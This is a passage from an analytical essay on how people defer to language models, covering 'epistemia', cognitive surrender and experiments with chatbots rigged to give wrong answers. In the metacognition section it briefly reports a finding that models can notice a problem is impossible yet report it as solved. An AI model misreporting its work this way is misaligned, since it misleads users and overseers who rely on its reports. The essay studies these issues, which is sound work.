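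Motivation is the fourth difference. Emotions and goals direct a person's attention and determine what she counts as success. Training on human feedback makes a model behave as if it had preferences, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that the training doesn't give it any. They cite earlier research on strange side effects of this training, in which models refused to approve harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one for the same purpose.

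The claim about causality is that people ask what would have happened if something had been different, while models rely on correlations. The evidence is that models did much worse on questions about unfamiliar or hypothetical causes. These results come from particular models at a particular time, so they only weakly support a claim about the limits of all language models.

The sixth difference, metacognition, matters most for whether human deliberation can remain in charge. Metacognition means keeping track of one's own thinking, including how sure one is. People can notice that they are unsure and withhold judgment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack this ability entirely, that they must always predict, and that "I'm not sure" is only a likely string of words when a model produces it.

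A language model must produce another token, but it need not answer the question, because the tokens can spell out "I don't know". OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half of the questions on SimpleQA. It is less clear whether such a reply reflects anything like doubt, which Rosa (2026) treats as an open question in *Can machines be uncertain?*. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), which tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, found that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved, so what a model detects does not reliably affect what it tells the user. A reader might be misled whether a model fails to detect a problem or fails to report it, but a developer has a better chance of fixing faulty reporting than of adding an ability that the system could never have.

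The last difference is value. A person who makes a judgment commits herself to it, and may lose money, friends or her reputation if she is wrong. A model's output is a prediction, and the model loses nothing if the prediction is wrong. This point resembles Mizrahi's argument that models cannot answer for their claims, and both hold however accurate the models become.

### From the differences to epistemia

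Readers cannot easily see these differences in the text. In the experiments reported in *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that people treat confidence as a sign of truth. For instance, jurors in a mock trial found the more confident witnesses more credible.

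Quattrociocchi and colleagues define epistemia as the condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". The user has an answer but has not judged it. The word has caught on in Italy, where the encyclopedia publisher Treccani lists it among the new words of 2026, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Epistemia, nuova malattia* (2026). In the terms defined earlier, the user keeps the final say but loses examination. This can happen even when the answer is correct. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect epistemia to get worse as models improve, because better answers are easier to accept unexamined.

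They are less clear about where the fault lies. In their paper, they call epistemia an "architectural phenomenon", which arises when people build such models into their ways of finding things out. But in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models", which implies that a careful reader could avoid epistemia while using the same model. This second account fits the definition better, because it is the reader who either evaluates an answer or doesn't. The 2025 paper includes no experiment on readers, but two of its authors later helped to run some. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report that access to AI advice made people much less willing to suspend judgment.

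The paper ends with recommendations in three areas:

- Evaluation: developers should test more than whether answers look right. They should check how a system handles uncertainty, whether its conclusions follow causes when the usual correlations break, and whether it abstains when it should.
- Governance: regulators should separate uses in which a model assists a decision from uses in which it effectively makes the decision. Where the stakes are high, a named person should review the output, and users should be told what the system did not do, such as check its sources.
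- Education: people should learn to tell retrieved evidence from generated text, to check claims in proportion to the stakes, and to know when to ask an expert.

Most of this is sensible even if the argument behind it fails, but the tests create a difficulty for that argument because they all measure what a system does. If a model passed them all, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have to say either that it had acquired some metacognition and causal reasoning, or that it still lacked both and the tests could not detect this. The first answer would mean giving up the claim that the differences are built into language models. If they gave the second, it is hard to see what evidence could ever count against that claim.

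### Whether a different process can give a reason to believe

Even if all seven differences are real, they show only that a model's answer is not a human kind of judgment. The answer could still be a good reason to believe what it states. A thermometer's reading is a good reason to believe the room is at that temperature, because the reading would have been higher in a warmer room. Nagarjuna (2026) develops this idea for scientific instruments and argues that trust should depend on how well the chain connecting a claim to the world is calibrated. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as a tool that extends what people can know, but leaves open whether AI could come to know things itself.

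For a language model, much of this chain depends on people who observed something and wrote it down, so it is weak wherever few people did.

The process does matter for predicting when a good record will stop being a good guide. Suppose a rater judges 100 news sites, half of them reliable, by tone alone. If 45 of the reliable sites write soberly and 45 of the unreliable ones write luridly, the rater gets 90 right. Then 40 of the lurid, unreliable sites start using a chatbot to write sober prose. The rater, using the same method, now gets only 50 right, which is no better than chance. Anyone who knew only the earlier score would have had no warning. The models that rejected reliable right-leaning outlets may have had a similar weakness, and a person who judges sites by how professional their writing is would have one too.

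Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept all of this, because they object that readers skip the evaluation even when the answer is right. But a person who reads a thermometer also skips it and is no worse off. To treat the chatbot differently, they need one of the reasons already given against deference, such as a lack of testing on the reader's kind of question or a loss of understanding.

### Walks, tools and proof checkers

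A model produces its text one token at a time, and in the formula the probability of each token depends on the entire text so far. The image of a walk from word to word wrongly suggests that each step depends only on the last word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and nobody could store a table of links between them. A model therefore has to compute the probabilities, and the image of a walk leaves out how it does so. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) make a similar objection in *Beyond Epistemia*.

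The description is also too general. It fits a pocket calculator, which moves from "7 × 8 =" to "56" with probability 1, yet the calculator's answers are still connected with arithmetic.

A language model's probabilities carry some information about which continuations are true. When Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that compares two answers from the model to the same question, the share of wrong answers among those Gemini 3 Pro gave fell from about 28% to 13%. Comparing answers could not have this effect if the probabilities were unrelated to the truth. But the check cannot catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

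Describing language models as imitating judgment is even less useful when they use tools. When a chatbot searches the web, the page it finds becomes part of the text that determines its next words, and so does the result or error message when it writes and runs a program. Formal proofs are the clearest case, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules, however well the proof reads. In *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (2026), a post on a Springer Nature research site, Hila calls such proofs the sharpest case of reliably true knowledge that people can use without understanding.

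Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that outside mechanisms can constrain a model, but they call search, tools and memory "partial mitigations" that supply neither belief nor accountability and may simply make the output more persuasive. This worry is fair when nobody opens the links an answer cites, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker, whose result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is.

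*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes extending a requirement like the proof checker's to other subjects. When the stakes are high, a system could assert or deny a claim only if it also supplied a certificate that anyone could inspect and dispute. Otherwise, it would have to return "Undetermined". A reader's reason to believe the claim would then be the certificate, whatever process produced the claim. But most claims outside mathematics have no certificate as strong as a checked proof, so somebody would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

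### Differences of calibration

Some critics deny that the seven differences separate two kinds of thinking. They argue that no finite reasoner, human or artificial, can be certain what past cases imply about new ones. Both therefore have to decide what to do in roughly the same way, by acting when they are confident enough and otherwise checking, asking or abstaining. People learn how far to trust their confidence from what happens to them, and models learn it from patterns in data. On this view the real difference is calibration, or how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain.

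The evidence for this reply is mixed. GPT-4 was fairly well calibrated before its training on human feedback, which is hard to explain if it had nothing like confidence. Tremblay's *Shared Minds* (2026) suggests that the statistical mechanisms of AI may differ less from biological minds than they first appear to. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* describes experiments by Blakeley McShane and colleagues in which popular models made the same mistakes as people when interpreting statistical results. This last finding is weaker support than it looks, because models learn from human writing and would pick up human mistakes even if they were only imitating it.

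The critics seem to be right about metacognition. Models can do it, though unevenly and often badly, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues say they cannot do it at all. The critics' reply works less well for value. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above L/(1+L), where L is the penalty for a mistake. A well-calibrated model can estimate that chance, but L depends on who would suffer from a mistake and how badly. In a pub quiz, L might be 1, so a model that is 80% sure should answer. For a drug dose, L might be 99, and 80% is far too low. A person has to set the penalty or accept the model's estimate of what people care about.

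### Judgment as a joint practice

Cabitza and Colombo accept that epistemia is a real danger, but think that Quattrociocchi and colleagues explain it with the wrong comparison. That comparison sets a person who has a body, a history, and colleagues and institutions that correct her mistakes against a bare model, without the search tools and interface that usually come with it or the people and organizations that use it. Cabitza and Colombo argue that this setup creates much of the gap between the two. They also object to matching the stages of human judgment with those of the model one by one. Treating tokenization as the machine's poor version of perception is, they suggest, like treating the movement of a pen as a poor version of the legal argument someone writes with it.

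Cabitza and Colombo point out that people often mistake correlation for cause, express too much confidence and fail to suspend judgment. Science is reliable largely because written records, replication and hostile reviewers expose such errors. People do much worse without this support. For example, the participants in Rome, working alone with six websites and a time limit, could not tell the reliable sites from the unreliable ones, though Cabitza and Colombo do not use this example.

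Cabitza and Colombo would therefore assess the whole sequence from the user's prompt, through the generated text and its interpretation and checking, to its use and consequences. They compare two clinicians who use the same model. The first asks it questions directly. The second uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, shows them separately from the model's own text, and displays conflicts between sources. She must also verify and countersign any claim before it enters a patient's record. This arrangement lets her trace a claim to its source and dispute it, and lets everyone see who is responsible for it, so Cabitza and Colombo reject the verdict that such additions are only partial mitigations. The additions can improve what the clinician and the system do together, even though they do not give the model beliefs.

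They call the underlying problem "epistemic schizologia", the separation of text that looks like reasoned knowledge from the evidence, criticism and responsibility that could support it. Even a true answer can have this fault, for example if it presents a disputed interpretation as settled. Designers contribute by presenting plausible text as a finished result, and users contribute by mistaking a persuasive answer for the grounds for accepting it.

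Their design programme asks that users be able to trace a claim to its sources, that systems show gaps and disagreements, and that organizations keep track of who is responsible for what. It also has a commitment to what they call users' epistemic agency. A formal right to approve or reject the machine's proposal is not enough for this. When the consequences are serious, a system should help its users to:

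- compare claims with the evidence;
- revise what the machine wrote, and what people wrote;
- ask for other interpretations;
- give reasons for accepting a claim, rejecting it or suspending judgment.

Cabitza and Colombo want users to recognise when a claim needs checking and to have the skill, access and authority to check it. They do not want users to distrust everything or control every operation. A system that speeds up decisions may save time but eventually leave its users dependent on it if they lose the ability to inspect the evidence. Designers should therefore ask which effort a system removes. Taking over some of a doctor's clerical work leaves her more attention for hard cases, unlike taking over her review of the evidence.

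This demands examination as well as the final say, so it is more precise than a general call for human oversight. However, the two clinicians are hypothetical. A busy clinician could countersign every claim without reading it, and her records would look the same as a careful clinician's. Cabitza and Colombo partly answer this problem, since they also want evaluators to measure whether users recover sources, find errors and abstain when they should.

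A harder problem for Cabitza and Colombo is that their theory does not require a person to examine claims. If a whole practice gives a claim its standing as knowledge, a practice in which one machine checks another's work might do so too. They insist that people and organizations must answer for the consequences, but a hospital can accept responsibility for a claim that none of its staff has examined. Their commitment to users' agency therefore needs a separate defence, for example that without it many people might share the same errors or lose the skills needed to notice them.

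## Experiments with an assistant that is wrong half the time

A countersigned record cannot show whether a clinician read the claims in it. An experimenter can learn more by planting mistakes and watching whether anyone catches them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) did this with a chatbot that gave wrong answers about half the time. The researchers, both at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 1,372 people. The data cover 9,593 trials, each one person's attempt at one puzzle.

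### Seven puzzles and a hidden prompt

Shaw and Nave took seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first thought. Each puzzle has one right number and one tempting wrong one. In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

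Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 participants. Of these, 121 worked on the puzzles alone, and 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. This second group could ignore the chatbot or ask it about anything. If they asked about the puzzle in front of them, a hidden prompt, chosen at random for each puzzle, made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Both answers came with a short explanation. Participants typed in their own final answers.

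Shaw defends the optional chatbot in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. He thinks showing people a ready-made "AI answer" is no substitute for letting them decide whether, when and how to ask. Letting people choose makes the experiment more like ordinary use, but it also makes some results harder to interpret, because people who chose to ask may differ from people who did not.

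### What people did with wrong answers

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they consulted it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

The experiment is close to the rough test of examination described earlier, because a wrong answer to a puzzle like this has much worse support than a right one. People rejected 7.3% of the right answers and 20.2% of the wrong ones. This suggests they examined the answers to some extent, but doing so made a difference in only about 13 of every 100 consultations.

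The chatbot also made people more confident. On a 100-point scale, people working alone rated their confidence in their answers at 65.3 on average, and people with the chatbot rated theirs at 77.0. Those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave describes this result as the second sign of surrender, after the drop in accuracy.

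Part of the extra confidence was justified, though, because the accuracy of people with the chatbot also rose by more than five points, to about 51% overall. If we read the confidence scale as a percentage, people working alone overrated themselves by about 20 points and people with the chatbot by about 26. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports a Finnish experiment in which some 500 people answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with AI. The AI users also overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate self-assessments.

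### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which Shaw and Nave picked at random to measure their accuracy without it. Almost half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit still solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, but 12.1% when it was wrong. The first figure is far higher than the 46.9% that people solved with unlimited time and no chatbot.

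Study 3 tested whether pay and feedback would make people more careful. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the group that got neither.

The paid group also rejected right advice less often (7.8%, against 12.4%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of everything the chatbot told them. This improvement is not easy to achieve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Richer presentations made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them distinguish the two.

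Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so their results cannot show which of the two helped. An incentive alone may not fully solve the problem, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know" even when they had an incentive to be accurate. In ordinary life, people usually have reasons to want a right answer, but they get instant feedback much less often. Feedback let Shaw and Nave's participants discover that the chatbot was unreliable, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or an abbreviation may never learn that the answer was wrong.

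### Who resisted

Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. In Study 1, a one-standard-deviation difference in trust multiplied the odds by about 3.5. People who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were much less likely to follow wrong advice. We would expect this if people catch errors mainly by solving the puzzle themselves.

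Need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys thinking hard, was a less consistent predictor. In Study 1, people who scored high on it used the chatbot less, but when they did use it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. When Shaw and Nave pooled all the experiments, they found that such people did resist its mistakes more.

Some participants resisted by hardly using the chatbot. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 opened it once or never, and they did about as well as people without a chatbot. They trusted AI less than the others did and enjoyed thinking slightly more, but they scored no higher on the intelligence test.

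These are correlations, and participants filled in the questionnaires after the puzzles. Someone who had just relied on the chatbot for seven puzzles may have reported more trust in AI for that reason. Relying on the chatbot is less likely to have affected the intelligence scores.

### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave interpret these results through a theory of how people think. Many psychologists distinguish fast, effortless thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Nave's examples are 2 + 2, which most people answer without effort, and 1,347 × 12, which they have to work out. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, "artificial cognition", which takes place outside the brain. A person may use it to support her deliberation or to replace it.

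The theory distinguishes two ways of using an AI system, cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender. In offloading, a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole, as when she uses a calculator and notices that the result is absurd. In surrender, she accepts the system's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny. Only offloading is compatible with examination as defined earlier.

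To measure surrender and offloading, Shaw and Nave looked at trials in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted a trial as surrender if the person followed the wrong answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. Across the studies, 73.2% of these trials were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but got the puzzle wrong anyway. With pay and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%. Under time pressure, offloading fell to 6.2%.

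The measure records only people's answers, which is a serious weakness for a distinction about how people think. A participant who works through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrives at 10 cents, then asks the chatbot and gets the same number counts as having surrendered, although she formed her own view first. Another who opens the chat, skips the reply and types 5 cents counts as having offloaded, although she handed nothing over. The measure also cannot be used when the chatbot is right, because careful and careless users then give the same answer. The 73.2% is best read as the rate at which people failed to correct the chatbot, and some unknown part of it is surrender.

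Other researchers have begun to use the distinction outside the laboratory. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. Calculators and search engines had saved time without a similar loss of knowledge, and the paper attributes the difference to surrender. Surrender may well be the cause, but students who spend less time on a problem would probably learn less from it even if they judged every answer carefully.

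The experiments give less support to the idea of a third system, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises as the theory that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Accuracy would also have risen and fallen with any other source that people tend to believe, such as a trusted colleague or an answer key, if that source had been wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave had no such comparison group, so they cannot say how much of the effect is specific to AI.

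### When a half-wrong assistant still helps

People with access to the chatbot did better overall than people without it, even though it was set up to give wrong answers about half the time. Their accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that averages about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people without the chatbot. News coverage has concentrated on the drop from 45.8% to 31.5%.

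The same figures show how bad the chatbot could be before people would have been better off without it. Shaw and Nave do not make this calculation. Suppose the chatbot is right with probability *p* and people go on using it in the same way. Access then makes no difference when

*p* × 71.0 + (1 − *p*) × 31.5 = 45.8

which gives a *p* of about 0.36. An assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would have improved their scores. The last column of the table gives this break-even point for Study 1 and for both groups in Study 3.

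| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All puzzles with chatbot | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 31% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 53% |

The group with pay and feedback gained nothing from the chatbot, even though it was the best at spotting mistakes. These people could solve 64.2% of the puzzles on their own, so an assistant that was right half the time could do little to help them, and they still followed more than half of its wrong answers. Their break-even point is uncertain because the unaided figure comes from a single puzzle per person. The margin of error in that figure alone means the break-even point could be anywhere between about 34% and 71%.

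A gain in accuracy does not show that people examined the assistant's suggestions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system will score well while merely complying.

The earlier formula for reviewing a model's answers can also be used to compare judging the chatbot's answers with simply copying them. Each puzzle has only one right number, so rejecting a right answer always loses a point. In Study 3, people without pay or feedback rejected 12.4% of right answers, and people in their situation replaced roughly 18% of wrong answers with right ones. For them, judging beats copying only if the chatbot is right less than about 60% of the time. The group with pay and feedback rejected 7.8% of right answers and replaced 37.1% of wrong answers with right ones, which raises the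 limit to about 83%.

A current chatbot that was not made to give wrong answers would almost certainly do better than 83% on puzzles this simple. If accuracy were all that mattered, even the most careful group should then have copied every answer. People would also make more mistakes by leaving the chatbot closed than by trusting it too much. If it were right 95% of the time and people used it as they did in Study 1, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, mainly because they would still do nearly half of them on their own.

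### How many answers the wrong advice changed

The figure of 79.8% covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot, and these tended to trust AI more, so it is not the share of all participants whom the chatbot misled. Across all the trials in which the chatbot was set to be wrong, people asked it and copied its answer about 42% of the time. People who never opened the chat might have rejected more of its answers if they had seen them. The comparison between 45.8%, 71.0% and 31.5% avoids this problem because it includes everyone and Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random.

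Many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice. Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, but they had a group without a chatbot. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses such groups to estimate how many people would have disagreed with the advice, and then how many of those people the advice persuaded.

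A simplified version of that method works here if we assume that people who did not open the chat did as well as they would have without it. The chatbot giving wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all trials, and people consulted it on 52.8% of them, so about 27 right answers were lost per 100 consultations. People copied the wrong answer in about 80 of those 100, so in roughly 53 they would have been wrong anyway.

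By the same calculation, right advice added about 46 right answers per 100 consultations. Without help, people got about 46 of every 100 puzzles right and 54 wrong. Right advice therefore led about 85% of those who would have failed to the right answer, while wrong advice misled a little under 60% of those who would have succeeded. These estimates are rough, since the people who asked for advice may have been better or worse at the puzzles than the rest. They suggest that people who could solve a puzzle had some protection against a bad answer, which the 79.8% figure doesn't show, although wrong advice still had a large effect.

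The choice of mistakes matters too. In *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, the commentator Alberto Romero (2026) is not surprised by the findings but stresses that the planted wrong answers feel right. A participant who first thought of 10 cents and then heard it from the chatbot would have taken this as confirmation. Many of a chatbot's real mistakes, such as an invented meaning for "PGGB", match nothing the reader already believes. That might make her more suspicious, or it might leave her with nothing to check the answer against. Either way, the 79.8% figure is weak evidence of how often she would accept it.

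Shaw says in the Capitol Forum call that participants needed only a little checking to find out whether the chatbot was right. This is probably too optimistic for some of them. In *What does the CRT measure?*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) discusses an experiment that removed the tempting answer and offered four options, one of them correct. People still chose wrongly 27% of the time, though the researchers had urged them to think. Levy also argues that the wording of these puzzles works like a hint, and that people who give the tempting answer may be deferring to that hint. He thinks such deference can be rational even when it leads to a mistake. If so, some participants got the same wrong answer from two apparently reasonable sources, the puzzle's wording and the chatbot.

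### Whether surrender is a mistake

Someone who cannot solve a puzzle and expects ChatGPT to be right nearly always has good reason to accept its answer. If participants made a mistake, it was trusting the chatbot's reputation. They had no way of knowing that the chatbot they were using was much worse than usual, and without feedback they could not easily find out.

Shaw and Nave largely accept this. They write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best thing to do. In the call with The Capitol Forum, Nave says that if the AI is right, it makes sense to surrender to it. This is close to the pre-emption thesis, although Shaw and Nave worry more than Zagzebski does that people may not notice when they have deferred, or why.

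"Surrender" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because it suggests a failure. The definition covers both a person who stops examining answers because she has good reason to trust a well-tested system and one who believes whatever she reads. The experiments did not record why people trusted the chatbot, so their results do not distinguish the two.

People do not surrender in every setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. When teams started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them only 1.7% of the time. They were more likely to err by ignoring good advice, and missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it. But when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the teams gave up a right one more than 10% of the time.

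These rates are far below the estimate of nearly 60% from Shaw and Nave's data. The teams had their own answer before they took the advice, and their members could argue with each other. According to Dolan, Shaw advises people who want to protect their skills to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it. The comparison fits that advice but does not prove it, since the questions, the people and the AI systems all differed.

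It is also unclear what happens over months of use. Shaw describes a person who gets good code from a chatbot, comes to trust it, and then relies on it for questions about mental health, where its record may be very different. The person begins by offloading and slips into surrender without noticing. This is plausible, but each participant saw only seven puzzles, all of one type, in a single session. Shaw and Nave acknowledge both limits, and Shaw says they plan to study surrender in medicine, law and education next.

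## Experiments on saying "I don't know"

A careful person could work out the answers to all of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but many questions can't be answered by reasoning alone. Someone who sees "PGGB" for the first time cannot deduce what it stands for, and her best response may be to suspend judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether access to an AI system makes people less willing to suspend judgment. They registered their plans for four of them in advance, and the fifth was a near-copy of the first.

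### Questions chosen to fool the model

All the participants answered the same six questions about films. For example, they had to say what animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, and what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Viewers can see these details, but few people write about them, so a model that has learned mostly from text tends to invent an answer. The experiments used StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time. Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but the model answered a Fiat 500 in one case and an Alfa Romeo in another, where it also named the wrong actress.

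Marcoccia and colleagues wanted wrong answers because accepting good advice is sensible, and people with a chatbot that is usually right may say "I don't know" less often because they now know more. They argue that when the advice is nearly always wrong, a drop in "I don't know" responses cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But these participants, like Shaw and Nave's, had no way of knowing that the tool was unreliable, so the design cannot show that accepting its advice was unreasonable.

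Participants typed their answers and could always decline to give one. Two of the researchers read every response. They counted a blank, an admission of ignorance or random typing as suspension of judgment, and a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. The two agreed almost completely. They had also planned to check their coding with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but both models were unreliable at the task.

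The rule counts a blank box as suspended judgment, even when a bored participant leaves it blank to finish a £0.30 survey and has not judged anything. If an answer is on the screen, the same participant may copy it instead. Some of the fall in suspension could come from such participants.

### How often people suspended judgment

In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions, and about half of them could send each question to the model. People without access to the model suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with access. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b instead showed anyone who asked one of three recorded answers to the question, chosen at random. The rates in that study were 44% without access and 3% with it.

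The later experiments also used recorded answers. Study 4 automatically displayed one beside every question, much as search engines now place AI summaries above their results. When no money was at stake, suspension of judgment fell from 35% to 1%.

| Experiment | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
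| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, people without stakes got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI, even though the AI groups answered more questions. AI access was assigned at random, so the advice must have displaced about two-thirds of the right answers people would otherwise have given. This is slightly more than the estimate of just under 60% from Shaw and Nave's data.

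The recorded answers also show that participants did little checking. Two of the 18 matched an acceptable answer, one describing the turtle in *Momo* as green and the other giving the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham* white shirts with dark blue trim. Someone who copied every answer would have been right 11% of the time, or 6% if the coders rejected the blue trim. Without stakes, the groups with AI were right between 7% and 11% of the time, which on average is about as often as someone who copied every answer. They could decline any question, so they had the final say throughout.

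### Ten cents a question

In Studies 2, 3 and 4, about half of the participants had money at stake. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment, so answering paid on average only if the answer had more than a 50% chance of being right. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people suspend judgment more often, but that AI would weaken this effect.

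The prediction about AI failed. In Study 2, higher stakes hardly changed suspension in either group. Participants had seen the payment rule only once, at the start, so Study 3 included a reminder with every question. Higher stakes then raised suspension by about 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, and the difference between those two increases could easily be due to chance. Study 4 gave a similar result.

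Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI and stakes act largely independently, but the data are too noisy to settle this. In an average of the three experiments that gives more weight to the more precise ones, AI reduced the effect of stakes by about 2 points, with a margin of error of more than 4 points. The effect of stakes without AI was only 5 or 6 points, so AI could have cancelled it or even strengthened it a little.

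The payment rule also gives a price for bad advice. In Study 3, people with stakes and no AI got 27% of the questions right, suspended judgment on 41% and got the other 32% wrong. People with stakes and AI got 16% right, suspended judgment on 8% and got 76% wrong. Their average results per question were

without AI: 10 × (0.27 − 0.32) = −0.5 cents

with AI: 10 × (0.16 − 0.76) = −6.0 cents

Over six questions, that is a loss of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it, nearly as much as the £0.30 people received for taking part. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

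Replacing an "I don't know" with a wrong answer costs 10 cents, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one costs 20. By this estimate, about three-fifths of the extra loss came from people saying "I don't know" less often, and about two-fifths came from their giving fewer right answers.

Stakes did make people with AI more accurate. In Studies 2 and 3, people asked for advice less often when there were stakes (in Study 3, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3). This cannot explain the improvement in Study 4, where nobody could avoid the advice and accuracy still doubled from 7% to 14%, so people there must have rejected more of what they read. Marcoccia and colleagues end their results for Study 4 by writing that incentives help "specifically when AI advice is unavailable". But stakes helped only the people with AI, and those without it got 27% right either way, so "unavailable" is probably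 a slip for "available".

The researchers did not record whether participants looked elsewhere for answers, so it is unclear how people found the right ones. Participants worked online, and even those in the groups without AI could have opened a search engine or another chatbot. If many did, the experiments partly compare a bad assistant with a better one. The stakes were also small, and a larger penalty might have restored more of the missing "I don't know" answers.

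### What a better assistant would change

Marcoccia and colleagues asked three stronger models the six questions in July 2026. By the researchers' list of acceptable answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three. None identified Monica's car.

A participant who copied GPT-5.5 on all six questions would have gained 40 cents, while the average person without AI in Study 3 lost about 3 cents. With that assistant, saying "I don't know" would usually have been a mistake. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much chatbots harm their users in general. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether suspension of judgment would fall as far if the AI were usually right.

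People would probably say "I don't know" less often with a good assistant too, because participants had no obvious way to tell a good assistant from a bad one. Most of that fall would be harmless or useful, but not on the question about Monica, where GPT-5.5's wrong answer, a scooter, would look just like its five right ones. With a good assistant, people need to suspend judgment only on the few answers that are wrong. These experiments could not measure whether they can, because almost none of the advice was right. An experiment with a mostly reliable assistant could compare how often people say "I don't know" after its right answers and after its wrong ones.

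The questions also covered only films, a subject on which mistakes hardly matter. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why the effect should be limited to films, and it held for both famous and obscure ones. But people may be more willing to guess about a film than about the dose of a medicine.

### How people usually treat advice

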